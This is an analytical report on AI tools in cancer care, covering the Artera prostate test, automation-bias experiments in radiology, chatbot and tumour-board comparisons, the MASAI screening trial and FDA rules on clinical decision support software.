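The American company Artera sells a test that estimates whether a man with prostate cancer will benefit from adding a short course of hormone therapy to radiotherapy. The therapy suppresses male hormones, which many prostate cancers need to grow, but it can also cause hot flushes, weaker bones, and loss of sexual function and muscle. According to Spratt and colleagues, whose paper reports the test's development, most men who have radiotherapy alone never develop distant metastases (cancer that has spread to other parts of the body), so they would gain little or nothing from hormone therapy.

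The test analyses pathology slides, magnified images of biopsy tissue, rather than radiology scans. Its developers first trained a neural network to recognise patterns in more than 2.5 million small patches of tissue image from four trials, without giving it the patients' outcomes. They then combined these patterns with clinical data from 2,024 men to train a second model, which produces a score, called delta, for how much hormone therapy would reduce a man's risk of metastasis. The slide patterns and the Gleason score, a pathologist's grade of how abnormal the tissue looks, contributed more than 86% of the model's prediction.

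The 2,024 men came from two trials, one in which every man had hormone therapy and one in which none did. Both trials were randomised, but to answer other questions, so neither assigned hormone therapy at random. The randomised evidence comes from another trial that the developers had held back, in which 1,594 men had radiotherapy with or without four months of hormone therapy. Half of them were followed for at least 14.9 years.

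| Test result | Metastasis within 15 years, radiotherapy alone | With hormone therapy | Difference in percentage points | Gain must exceed harm by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (543 men) | 14.4% | 4.0% | 10.5 | 8.5 times |
| Negative (1,051 men) | 7.4% | 6.9% | 0.5 | about 200 times |
| All men | 9.8% | 5.9% | 3.9 | about 25 times |

(The difference for positive men is 10.5 before rounding.) The last column applies the threshold formula, assuming that the difference is the share of men whom the therapy spares a metastasis. Among positive men, about one in ten avoids a metastasis and the other nine take the hormones without that benefit. The therapy is therefore worth taking for a man who thinks avoiding a metastasis matters more than 8.5 times as much as four months of side effects without benefit. Many men would think so, but a man of 80 with a weak heart might not.

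This is good evidence that the test distinguishes men who gain more from men who gain less. The difference in effect between the two groups was larger than chance would readily explain (p = 0.01), and deaths from prostate cancer followed the same pattern. But the trial did not establish that men who test negative gain nothing. Their true benefit could plausibly be as high as 3.7 percentage points, which would justify treatment for anyone whose ratio was above about 26. The researchers also found no clear difference between the groups in how much the therapy extended life overall, though 78% of the deaths had causes other than prostate cancer, which would make such a difference hard to detect. Several of the paper's authors worked for Artera, including the two biostatisticians who tested the finished model.

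The developers called a man positive if his delta score was above the 67th percentile of the men used to develop the model. They chose this cut-off because it produced the largest difference in treatment effect between the two groups and kept both groups a useful size. Neither reason involves how patients weigh metastasis against side effects. A lower cut-off would have given more men a positive result. The average benefit of treatment among them would have been smaller, but some of them would still have wanted it.

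Artera's *NCCN Favorable Intermediate Risk Example Test Report* (2026) gives the hormone result as "positive" or "negative" and says that a positive patient "will likely benefit". The trial's figures don't support "likely". About 86% of positive men who had radiotherapy alone had no metastasis after 15 years, so hormones could not have prevented one in that time. A careful reader could work out the smaller probability of benefit from the example report's graphs of metastasis in each group. If the report printed that probability, the patient and his doctor could set their own threshold for treatment, although the way a probability is displayed can influence them too.

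### What the authorised version is for

On 31 July 2025, the FDA authorised ArteraAI Prostate for prognosis only (FDA, 2025). The software estimates a man's risk of distant metastasis and of death from prostate cancer within ten years. Its stated use is to assist physicians with "prognostic risk-based decisions", alongside other clinical information, for men aged 55 or over whose cancer has not spread. This version uses only slide images as input. A pathologist must confirm that the slide contains cancer and approve the report before it goes to the treating doctor.

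The validation study covered 886 patients at three American sites. The risk of metastasis within ten years was 28.1% in the high-risk category, 3.3% in the low-risk category and 8.1% overall. The FDA's review also gives results for African American men, which show why calibration needs checking in each group of patients. African American men in the low-risk category had a risk of 9.0%, which was higher than the overall risk in the study, while other men in that category had a risk of 2.9%. The study included only 72 African American men, so the 9.0% is very uncertain, and the FDA advises users to take the small number into account.

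The hormone-therapy prediction is part of a separate test that Artera runs in its own laboratory in Florida. According to the company's website, the FDA has not cleared or approved this test, but doctors can order it in all 50 states and American cancer guidelines recommend it. The FDA authorisation therefore covers only a prognosis, which doctors have to combine with other evidence about the effects of hormone therapy, and not the prediction that bears directly on the choice of treatment. In May, the FDA (2026) cleared a breast cancer product from Artera, again for prognosis. *Advances in Precision Diagnostics and Personalized Therapeutics for Prostate Cancer*, a 2026 review, describes pathology tests of both kinds as promising but not fully ready for routine use, partly because the evidence often comes from reanalysing old trials.

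Similar programs are being developed for radiology scans. Onc.AI's Serial CTRS uses CT scans to sort patients with advanced lung cancer by their risk of dying. The FDA has given it a "breakthrough" designation, which offers the developer closer contact with the agency but not permission to sell the program. A later press release, *Onc.AI Announces Positive External Validation of Onclara IO*, concerns a CT-based test for patients starting immunotherapy, which helps the immune system attack the cancer. *Deep-Learning Serial CT Prediction of Survival in Immunotherapy-Treated Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer* (2026) describes a program that uses successive CT scans to estimate how long patients already on immunotherapy will live. This estimate is a prognosis, and survival among treated patients cannot on its own show whether they would have done worse on another treatment.

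### What patients and doctors did with the result

Wegener, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence impact on decision-making regarding short-term ADT with prostate radiotherapy*, followed 200 Australian men due to have radiotherapy. Before the test, each man and his doctor separately recorded whether they favoured hormone therapy, then agreed on a decision. They repeated both steps after receiving the result, which combined the positive or negative label with a ten-year risk of metastasis.

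Before the test, the doctors favoured hormones for 92 of the men, but only 59 of the men wanted them. Each doctor and patient had discussed the same benefits and risks, so part of this gap may come from different thresholds. After the test, 55 of the 200 shared decisions changed (27.5%). Of the 74 men who had planned to take hormones, 52 decided against them, while 3 of the other 126 decided to take them.

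The 30 men with a positive result are the most informative group, because 17 of them decided against the therapy. Of the 13 whose ten-year risk of metastasis was below 3%, 12 refused it. Of the 17 whose risk was between 3% and 10%, 12 accepted. These choices roughly match the threshold formula. The median risk was 2.5% among the positive men who refused and 5.1% among those who accepted. If hormones cut a positive man's risk by about two thirds, as in the earlier trial, the benefit would be less than 2 percentage points at the lower risk and more than 3 at the higher. With the risk shown beside the label, patients and doctors could overrule the developers' cut-off.

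The study had no control group, so some of the men might have changed their minds after a second conversation even without the test. Artera was a partner in the research and employed two of the authors. The results also cannot show whether the men who dropped hormone therapy were right to, because it will take years to find out whose cancer spreads. Only 15% of these men tested positive, compared with 32% of the intermediate-risk men in the validation study described in Artera's example report, so the fixed cut-off gives very different proportions of positive results in different groups of patients.

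### Choosing a radiation dose with and without AI

Hormone therapy is a yes-or-no choice, but many treatment decisions concern an amount. In *Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology*, Niraula, Cuneo and colleagues (2025) asked clinicians how much radiation to give a patient partway through treatment at each remaining session. The study used ARCliDS, software that estimates how well the treatment is working and recommends a dose.

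Niraula and colleagues recruited 13 radiation oncologists and trainees from two American institutions. Nine of them assessed 8 patients with lung cancer and eight assessed 9 patients with liver cancer (four clinicians did both). All the patients had already finished treatment. For each patient, the clinician looked at the scans and the treatment plan and chose a dose. The software then showed its recommendation, with the estimated probability of controlling the tumour and of harming healthy tissue across a range of doses, and the clinician chose again. This produced 144 pairs of decisions.

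The clinicians changed 41 of the 72 lung decisions (57%) and 34 of the 72 liver decisions (47%). They usually moved towards the recommendation, and tended to move further when their first choice had been further from it. Nobody made a second choice without the AI, so some of these changes may have come from looking at the case again. Clinicians agreed with each other somewhat more afterwards, but still not much. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement rose from 0.10 to 0.20 for lung cancer and from 0.12 to 0.20 for liver cancer.

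Two clinicians never changed a lung dose. One wrote that several major trials had found no benefit from raising the dose, so it was hard to have confidence in the recommendations. For a liver patient, the same clinician noticed that the estimated chance of controlling the tumour was almost identical at every dose, and cut the dose from 7 to 4 gray per session, close to the software's recommendation of 4.2. The other clinician gave the recommendations the highest possible trust rating for every patient but still left every lung dose unchanged, so stated trust is a poor guide to whether someone will act on the advice.

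Clinicians also sometimes ignored the recommended dose and used the probabilities to find one they preferred, often to reduce the risk of complications. In these cases the software informed the clinician's decision. But the probabilities can still shift most decisions in the same direction. Of the changed liver decisions, 74% lowered the dose, whereas 76% of the changed lung decisions raised it. Niraula and colleagues attribute part of this difference to the training data. Treatment had controlled the tumour in 95 of the 99 liver patients whose records they used to train the software, so its estimate of control hardly varied with dose, and clinicians had mainly the risk of complications to weigh. The reductions were sensible if lower doses control these tumours just as well, but if the software had too few failures to learn from, clinicians may have been giving up some tumour control without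 being able to see it.

To judge whether the AI had improved the decisions, Niraula and colleagues multiplied the probability of controlling the tumour by the probability of avoiding complications. This score involves a value judgement. A dose with an 80% chance of control and a 20% chance of complications scores 0.64, about the same as a dose with 70% and 8%, but a patient with damaged lungs might strongly prefer the second. On average, the changed decisions scored 0.0011 higher for lung cancer and 0.0059 higher for liver cancer, though the median change for lung cancer was a slight decrease. Niraula and colleagues interpret the overall pattern as an improvement, but the evidence is weak because the differences are tiny and the software supplied both the advice and the probabilities used to score it.

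### From a likelihood to a recommendation

Someone has to apply a threshold to a likelihood before it can decide a treatment, whereas a recommendation to operate or give a drug already has a threshold built in, even if nobody has stated it. General-purpose chatbots can now produce such recommendations from a patient's written records, and researchers have begun comparing these recommendations with tumour boards' decisions.

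ESMO Daily Reporter's *Is artificial intelligence a reliable partner for multidisciplinary tumour boards?*, published by the European Society for Medical Oncology, describes a 2026 comparison at a cancer hospital in Hyderabad, India. The hospital's tumour board and ChatGPT, running either GPT-4 or GPT-5, each considered the same 106 cases. On the main question in each case, their answers agreed fully in 54.7%, partly in 33% and not at all in 12.3%. Agreement was highest on the aim of treatment, such as whether to attempt a cure, where 84.6% of decisions matched fully. On a scale from 0 to 2, agreement averaged 1.68 for radiotherapy and 1.40 for the choice of drugs. Drug choices involve more options and depend more on the patient's circumstances, so different thresholds and mistakes are both more likely.

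Agreement with the board does not prove that a recommendation is right, since the board may be wrong. In the cases of partial agreement at Hyderabad, the assessors preferred the AI's answer in 21 and the board's in 14. *Evaluating Large Reasoning Models Versus Human Multidisciplinary Teams in Lung Cancer Decision-Making* (2026) avoids this problem by grading the quality of the answers to 100 real cases from a Croatian hospital. Two oncologists from other hospitals graded them out of 5 without being told where each came from. GPT-5-Thinking averaged 4.90 in the first 50 cases and 4.79 in the rest, while the board averaged 4.14 and 4.34.

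These impressive grades are not fully comparable, because the AI's figure is the average of separate marks for its advice on scans, pathology and treatment, while the board received one overall mark. For treatment alone, the AI's average in the second group was 4.46, much closer to the board's 4.34. The AI also worked from written reports in which radiologists and pathologists had already interpreted the scans and slides. The graders marked the advice without seeing its results in patients, so the study could not show whether patients would have lived longer by following it.

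A percentage of agreement is also hard to interpret without knowing how often human experts agree with each other. In *Assessing ChatGPT-4 as a clinical decision support tool in neuro-oncology radiotherapy*, the chatbot matched a tumour board's decision about radiotherapy in 76% of 101 cases, while an independent specialist matched it in about 90%. The BEACON study, listed by TrialX, will give the same invented cases to five AI models and to two separate boards per cancer type. This should provide a fairer baseline.

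Agreement between several AI answers is not a second opinion either. *Role prompting modulates linguistic style but not clinical decision structure* tested GPT-5 in the roles of different specialists on 100 gastrointestinal cancer cases. Its answers matched those of the real boards in 78% to 84% of cases for the individual roles and in 87% when the roles voted. As the title suggests, the roles changed the wording more than the decisions, so a simulated board could repeat one model's mistake across several roles.

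A patient may also decide against the tumour board's recommendation. A program that recommended drugs and then surgery for Mrs Marsh would have scored full agreement with her board, although she chose a different treatment.

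## Do clinicians notice when the AI is wrong?

Mrs Marsh's radiologist caught two of the software's errors, the blood vessel and the collapsed lung, both of which were visible on the screen. If the software had not marked a second, smaller tumour, nothing on the screen would have prompted the radiologist to look there.

Automation bias includes both acting on wrong advice and overlooking what the software did not flag. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on AI risks, notes that people made both mistakes with older automation in fields such as aviation and links them to a preference for mental shortcuts. Trusting software that has missed something is also called "automation complacency", according to Knowable Magazine.

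Clinicians can also reject correct advice from the AI. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a 2024 statement by five radiology societies, calls this algorithmic aversion. Warning staff only about automation bias might make this aversion more common.

### What a second check is worth

Suppose 100 patients each have a lung nodule, a small growth that may be cancer. The software misses 5 of the nodules, and a radiologist working alone misses 10. If their errors are independent, a nodule that the software misses is no harder for her than any other, so she will miss 10% of those 5. The number that both miss is:

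100 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5

If she simply follows the software, all 5 stay missed, and her check adds nothing to the software's work even though she has signed the report.

She would still miss fewer nodules than she would alone, 5 instead of 10. On average, 9.5 patients would gain a diagnosis that she would have missed, and 4.5 would lose one that she would have made. A study that reported only the totals would show the improvement but not the 4.5 lost diagnoses.

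The figure of 0.5 is optimistic for two reasons. First, it assumes that she accepts every correct mark. If she wrongly rejected 4% of the 95 nodules that the software found, she would miss 3.8 of them, so rejecting correct marks can lead to nearly as many missed nodules as trusting the software when it is wrong. Second, it assumes that cases that are hard for the software are not hard for people. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which eight pathologists diagnosed the same cases with and without AI, at least four weeks apart. With the AI, they gave the same wrong diagnosis as the software 93 times. In 81 of those cases, the pathologist had also been wrong without it.

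### Experiments with wrong advice

The best-known experiment on wrong advice is by Dratsch and colleagues (2023). *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, reports that 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, a standard score for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The researchers chose a suggested category for each mammogram, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

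The least experienced readers correctly categorised 79.7% of mammograms when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced readers correctly categorised 82.3% and 45.5%. These gaps may overstate the harm wrong suggestions do compared with reading unaided, because correct suggestions may have raised the higher figures. A hospital would also be unlikely to keep using an AI product that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases.

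*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) used a commercial program's real errors and compared each reader's results with and without the AI. Ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, first read 60 mammograms unaided while a camera tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read them again with the AI's marks. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI had missed and 14 normal mammograms that it had wrongly flagged.

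The AI missed 14 cancers. The median reader found 71% of these (10 cancers) without the AI, but 39% (between 5 and 6) with it. The readers were experienced and had already seen the images once. With the AI, their eyes also settled on points in these images slightly less often, 0.44 times per second instead of 0.47. This change seems too small to explain the whole drop, so readers may have looked at some of the cancers and dismissed them because the AI had not marked them.

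Putting these rates into the nodule example gives a rough idea of what the radiologist's check is worth, though breast cancers and lung nodules may differ:

| How the radiologist reads the 5 nodules that the software missed | Share she also misses | Missed by both, per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Her errors are independent of the software's | 10% | 0.5 |
| She reads unaided, at the rate in Taib's study | 29% | 1.5 |
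| She reads with the AI's marks, at the rate in Taib's study | 61% | 3.1 |
| She follows the software completely | 100% | 5 |

False alarms had the opposite effect. Of the normal mammograms that the AI had marked, the median reader correctly cleared 21% without the AI and 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram that six of the ten readers marked as suspicious without the AI. Only two did so with it, even though the AI had put three marks on the images. Those marks had low suspicion scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100, which may have reassured the readers.

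*Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) lists the main limits of the study, which used one company's software, included few normal cases that the AI had left unmarked, and involved readers with little experience of AI. The readers also saw far more AI errors than they would in screening, which could have made them more suspicious or more confused.

Radiologists can be misled by AI advice that is only slightly wrong. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports an experiment in Milan in which six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms. The researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category, making them wrong but plausible. When the radiologists saw the advice before deciding, they followed the wrong recommendation in 65 of 180 cases (36%). When they saw it only after recording their own reading, they changed a correct answer to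 the wrong one in 61 of 180 (34%). Forming a view first therefore did little to protect these radiologists, at least when the wrong advice was close to their own answer.

The rate was much lower in the lung pathology trial, where following wrong AI advice turned a correct diagnosis into an incorrect one in only 0.2% of AI-assisted diagnoses. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the Milan figure is a share of the cases with wrong advice, while the pathology figure is a share of all cases, and the AI was presumably right in most of those. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), another pathology experiment, found an intermediate rate of 7% for wrong advice overturning a correct first judgement. Time pressure did not make this happen more often, but it seemed to worsen the resulting loss of performance. The number of patients automation bias harms in a hospital depends on both how often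 the software is wrong there and how readily people follow it.

### Radiologists who underuse good advice

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that radiologists could give AI too little weight and still let it mislead them. They recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 patients, with and without the AI's probabilities and with and without the patient's clinical history. Five specialist chest radiologists supplied the reference answers.

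The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Radiologists who saw the AI's probabilities moved their own estimates towards them, but on average became no more accurate. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced their average error by 4%. The AI's probabilities made radiologists more accurate when the probability of a condition was close to zero, and less accurate when it was intermediate.

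Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes that radiologists made at the same time. Radiologists gave the AI's information roughly a quarter of the weight they should have, which the researchers call automation neglect. Radiologists also treated that information as independent of their own reading, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

Suppose 10% of patients have a certain condition. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the probability at 50%. The AI also gives 50% because of the same shadow, so its answer adds no new information and she should stay at 50%. If she treats it as separate evidence, she will think the AI has raised the odds from 1:9 to 1:1, a factor of nine. Multiplying her own even odds by nine would take her to 9:1, or 90%. With the weight that Agarwal and colleagues estimated (0.26), the factor shrinks to 9^0.26, or about 1.8, and she ends up at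 64%, which is still too high even though she gave the AI less weight than separate evidence would deserve.

The AI in this experiment was an academic program from 2019, and the readings had no consequences for patients. A newer experiment, *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), gives some support to the finding of underuse. Its participants also gave too much weight to their own first assessments, even though the AI was often more accurate. They gave the AI more weight if they believed it was more accurate.

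An average effect near zero can hide large effects on individuals. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) analysed 140 radiologists from the same chest X-ray study, so their results are not independent confirmation. On an error scale from 0 to 100, the AI's effect on individual radiologists ranged from 1.3 points worse to 1.4 points better across all conditions. When they judged only whether an X-ray was abnormal, it ranged from 8.9 points worse to 5.6 points better. Less accurate radiologists did not consistently benefit more, which undermines the case for giving AI only to those who seem to need it. The AI helped less when its errors were larger.

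### Whether experience protects

In several experiments, experienced readers resisted wrong AI advice better than beginners. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) gave nine readers brain scans on which AI had sometimes marked a normal vessel as an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery that can burst. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) gave 20 trainee radiologists written descriptions of invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk.

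| Experiment | Outcome | Least experienced | Most experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Correct category, with right and then wrong advice | 80% → 20% | 82% → 46% |
| AuntMinnieEurope (Milan) | Followed wrong advice shown first | 42% | 30% |
| Brain aneurysm study | Rated the scan normal, without AI and then with a false alarm | 63% → 23% | 63% → 63% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | Correct next step, with right and then wrong risk estimate | 77% → 45% | 91% → 89% |

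The Turkish study by Dusunceli Atman and colleagues is particularly relevant to treatment likelihoods because its AI also gave a percentage. When the AI wrongly rated a cancer as lower risk, junior trainees chose the right next step in 48% of cases, compared with 92% when the estimate was sound. They had some doubts about the wrong estimates, rating their confidence in them at 3 out of 5, but senior trainees had more, rating theirs at 1. These estimates were out by at least 33 percentage points, and smaller errors may be harder to notice. Mrs Marsh's 30% could be double the correct figure and still look reasonable to everyone at her tumour board.

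Experience seems to protect clinicians less when the AI misses something than when it raises a false alarm. The brain scan results in the table concern false alarms, where an expert can inspect the marked vessel and recognise it as normal. Taib's readers had a median of 14 years' experience, but their detections still fell by nearly half when the AI left a cancer unmarked. Paola Clauser, a Viennese radiologist whose editorial Hall describes, draws the same contrast. She adds that experienced staff who are used to the AI performing well may not notice if it gets worse after a software update.

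Yu and colleagues found that neither years of experience, specialising in chest radiology nor familiarity with AI predicted who would benefit from it. This does not necessarily contradict the other experiments, which measured resistance to wrong advice. Yu measured the net effect of right and wrong advice, and a confident expert may resist both. The other experiments also had small groups, with only two radiologists at each level of experience in Milan.

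### Heatmaps and other explanations

Some programs explain their output with a heatmap, which colours the parts of the image that most influenced it. In Milan, heatmaps cut the share of wrong recommendations that radiologists followed from 36% to 18% when the advice came first, and from 34% to 17% when it came second. The least experienced readers improved most. The most experienced were still wrong in about one in six cases with altered advice.

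Heatmaps may help less with real errors. The researchers created the errors by changing the recommendation, and if the heatmaps still came from the original output, a radiologist could notice that the colours did not fit the category. When software is really wrong, its heatmap and its recommendation come from the same mistake. The heatmap session also came after the session with plain AI advice, so practice could explain part of the improvement. Filippo Pesapane, who led the experiment, warns in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that heatmaps show where the software found something but not why, and can make a wrong assessment more convincing.

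*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, found mixed results for heatmaps and similar methods, and better results for explanations based on examples. One study with 10 participants showed clinicians the evidence for and against a diagnosis, and another with 16 showed them similar past cases. Accuracy improved in both. The review suggests that such explanations work because they make clinicians compare alternatives, which a heatmap does not require. Studies this small cannot show how long the effect would last in a busy department.

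### Agreement in routine practice

Experiments last a few sessions, but a hospital may use the same software for years. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) examines the introduction of a program that checks scans for blood clots in the lungs at eight sites of an American hospital system. Its data cover 117,063 scans and 389 radiologists, from before and after the program was introduced. The alert usually came after the radiologist had opened the scan, so the program worked mainly as a check alongside her reading.

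Radiologists agreed with the program in 97% of cases when it found no clot and 84% when it flagged one. High agreement is expected when the program finds no clot, because only about one scan in ten showed a clot and two accurate readers working independently would also agree on most of the rest. Radiologists diagnosed clots that the program had not flagged in 1.6% of all scans, or about 15% of the scans in which they diagnosed a clot, so they were still looking for clots themselves. The records do not show how many of these clots were real.

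Radiologists rejected 30% of the program's positive findings in the first year, but only 12% by the second. They may have learned that the flags were usually right, or they may have stopped questioning them. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues could not tell these explanations apart, and add that fear of liability may have pushed radiologists to agree. As in Yu's study, radiologists' experience made no clear difference.

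The overall rate also hid large differences between radiologists, some of whom rejected half of the positive flags and others almost none. The radiologists who hovered over the program's key image most often and those who did so least often both agreed with its positive findings 81% of the time, while those in between agreed 91% of the time. A manager could not tell from the agreement rate alone whether a radiologist checked the alerts carefully or paid them little attention.

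### The MASAI trial

Despite these errors, AI usually improves cancer detection in reader studies. Zhao, Packer and colleagues combined 23 of these studies in *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* (2025). With AI, sensitivity, the share of cancers that readers found, rose from 67% to 79%. Specificity, the share of people without cancer whom they cleared, rose from 82% to 87%. However, there were concerns about bias in half of the 34 studies in the wider review. On average, about half of the cases in a study had cancer, far more than in screening.

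Good results on test cases have misled radiologists before. Pesapane notes that American clinics widely adopted an earlier generation of computer-aided detection for mammograms, but that later studies of hundreds of thousands of women did not find the expected benefit. A randomised trial in real screening is therefore much stronger evidence than good results on test cases.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results of the Swedish MASAI trial. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. In the AI group, the software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers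 by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, so no woman's result came from the AI alone.

The main outcome was interval cancer, a breast cancer that screening did not find and doctors diagnosed before the next screening round or within two years. Fewer interval cancers would suggest that screening had missed fewer cancers. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) gives the numbers of cancers.

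| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to show that AI-supported screening would not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than a chosen margin of 20%. The AI group's rate was 0.88 times the other group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. Since 1.18 is below 1.20, the trial met its aim. But the interval ranges from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so the 12% reduction in the headlines could be due to chance.

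The increase in cancers found at screening is clearer, with 76 more in groups of almost equal size. There were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers, so most of the remaining difference of 65 probably reflects cancers in the comparison group that nobody had found within two years. Some of the extra cancers found at screening would otherwise have appeared later, and finding them early may help those women, but others might never have caused harm. The higher sensitivity partly reflects these extra cancers, and later screening rounds will be needed to show how much they matter.

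An earlier analysis found that AI also cut radiologists' reading work by 44%. This is a strong case for the arrangement in a screening programme short of radiologists, although the trial took place in one country with one AI system, one type of mammography machine and moderately to highly experienced readers.

MASAI does not contradict Taib's experiment. In the nodule example, a radiologist who followed the software completely would still miss half as many nodules, because the software was better than she was. Because MASAI compared groups of women, it cannot identify which cancers a radiologist would have found if the AI had not given the mammogram a low score. Some of the 82 interval cancers could be of this kind. MASAI also cannot separate the effect of the marks from the effect of sending the highest-risk mammograms to two people. It tested decisions about whether to call women back for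 more tests, so it offers little guidance on how an oncologist would handle a wrong treatment likelihood.

### Loss of skill

A radiologist could also become worse at checking the AI's work if she gets less practice at reading scans without it. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI can highlight growths on the live video. *Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study that measured loss of skill directly, by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) at four Polish centres. They compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after the centres began using it routinely. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these colonoscopies before and 22.4% after.

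If the AI caused this fall, it is large enough to matter to patients. But the study compared two periods without assigning them at random, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the fall. The doctors may also have kept their ability to find adenomas but paid less attention on days when they knew the AI was off.

A newer trial did not find the same effect. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026) covered 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 doctors and measured how often they detected polyps, the wider group of growths that includes adenomas. Among the seven inexperienced doctors, the detection rate was 31.9% before they used AI, 39.5% while they used it and 36.3% when they worked without it again. The last rate was not clearly different from the first. The six experienced doctors' rate did not clearly change during or after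 AI use. With only 13 doctors, the trial can't rule out a modest loss or gain in skill.

Neither result transfers directly to radiology, because a doctor performing a colonoscopy has to spot a growth while the camera is moving, whereas a radiologist can go back to an image. The lung clot records can't show whether the radiologists, who by then rejected only 12% of the program's positive findings, could still find clots as well on their own. Once a site had the program, it was used routinely on the scans there, so researchers would need later readings made without it.

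## Where does United States law separate informing from deciding?

In the United States, whether the FDA regulates a program depends mostly on the kind of data it analyses, and much less on how often clinicians catch its errors. Congress set the current boundary in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, which removed some clinical decision support from the legal definition of a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency reads that law. This guidance was issued on 29 January with a small correction to the 6 January version. It is not binding, so a company may take a different approach if it satisfies the law.

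### The four criteria

Software escapes device regulation only if it meets all four criteria in the Act. Its maker must intend it to:

1. work without acquiring, processing or analysing a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from equipment that measures the body;
2. display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's records, clinical guidelines or published studies;
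3. support a health professional, or give one recommendations, about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease;
4. let that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so as not to rely primarily on them.

The criteria concern what the maker intends, so a program could in principle meet the last one even if the doctors at some hospital accepted all its advice without reading it.

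The FDA gives little reasoning for the criterion on images beyond the words of the statute and its own long practice of regulating such products. It reads "analyse" broadly, to include measuring something on a scan, sharpening the image, identifying a normal organ, and finding the size, shape or location of a suspected nodule. It also counts pathology slides as medical images, as well as photographs taken for other reasons if software examines them for a medical purpose.

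The FDA treats genetic data in a similar way. A program that reads a file of a patient's genetic variants and recommends approved drugs is a device. But a program is not a device if a doctor types in the result of an FDA-authorised test for EGFR mutations, which occur in some lung cancers, and the program lists the matching drugs. Both programs could name the same drug. The FDA's examples suggest that it treats them differently because, in the second case, it has already reviewed the test that turns the raw data into something the doctor understands.

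The FDA lets software's recommendations inform or influence a decision but not replace or direct the professional's judgement. A list of treatment options meets this criterion, even if it is ranked by priority. An alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, does not meet it because the alarm's output is specific. A ranked list is less neutral than this distinction implies. To rank surgery above radiotherapy for Mrs Marsh, a program has to weigh the chance of a cure against a long recovery, and a busy doctor may not read past the first line.

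The FDA regards software for time-critical decisions as a device because of automation bias. It reasons that a professional who has to act at once is unlikely to have time to examine the basis of a recommendation. It would not regulate a program that estimates the risk of future heart trouble from a patient's weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it would regulate one that uses the same information to estimate the risk over the next 24 hours. The law firm Cooley objects in its client note on the guidance, *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, that doctors make urgent decisions all the time and that the FDA supports its concern with a single paper from 2004. Newer experiments support the general concern, though in one of them time pressure did not make pathologists give in to wrong advice more often.

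The FDA recommends that makers meet the criterion on independent review by naming the intended users and patients, listing the information the program uses, explaining in plain language how they developed and tested it, and showing what is missing or unusual for the individual patient. In one of the FDA's examples, a program reads a woman's records, including her latest mammography report, and lists follow-up options. Its maker trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 sites, but the program fails the criterion and is therefore a device because the maker does not adequately disclose what information the program takes from the records, how the cases were spread across sites and ethnic groups, or which variables most influenced a recommendation.

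Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, conclude that the FDA now expects less detail than it did in its 2022 guidance, whose disclosure requirements seemed to them virtually impossible to meet. Even full disclosure would be a limited safeguard, because it would show Mrs Marsh's oncologist whether the developers had tested a program on patients like Mrs Marsh but would not let the oncologist recalculate the result or provide time to read the documents between appointments.

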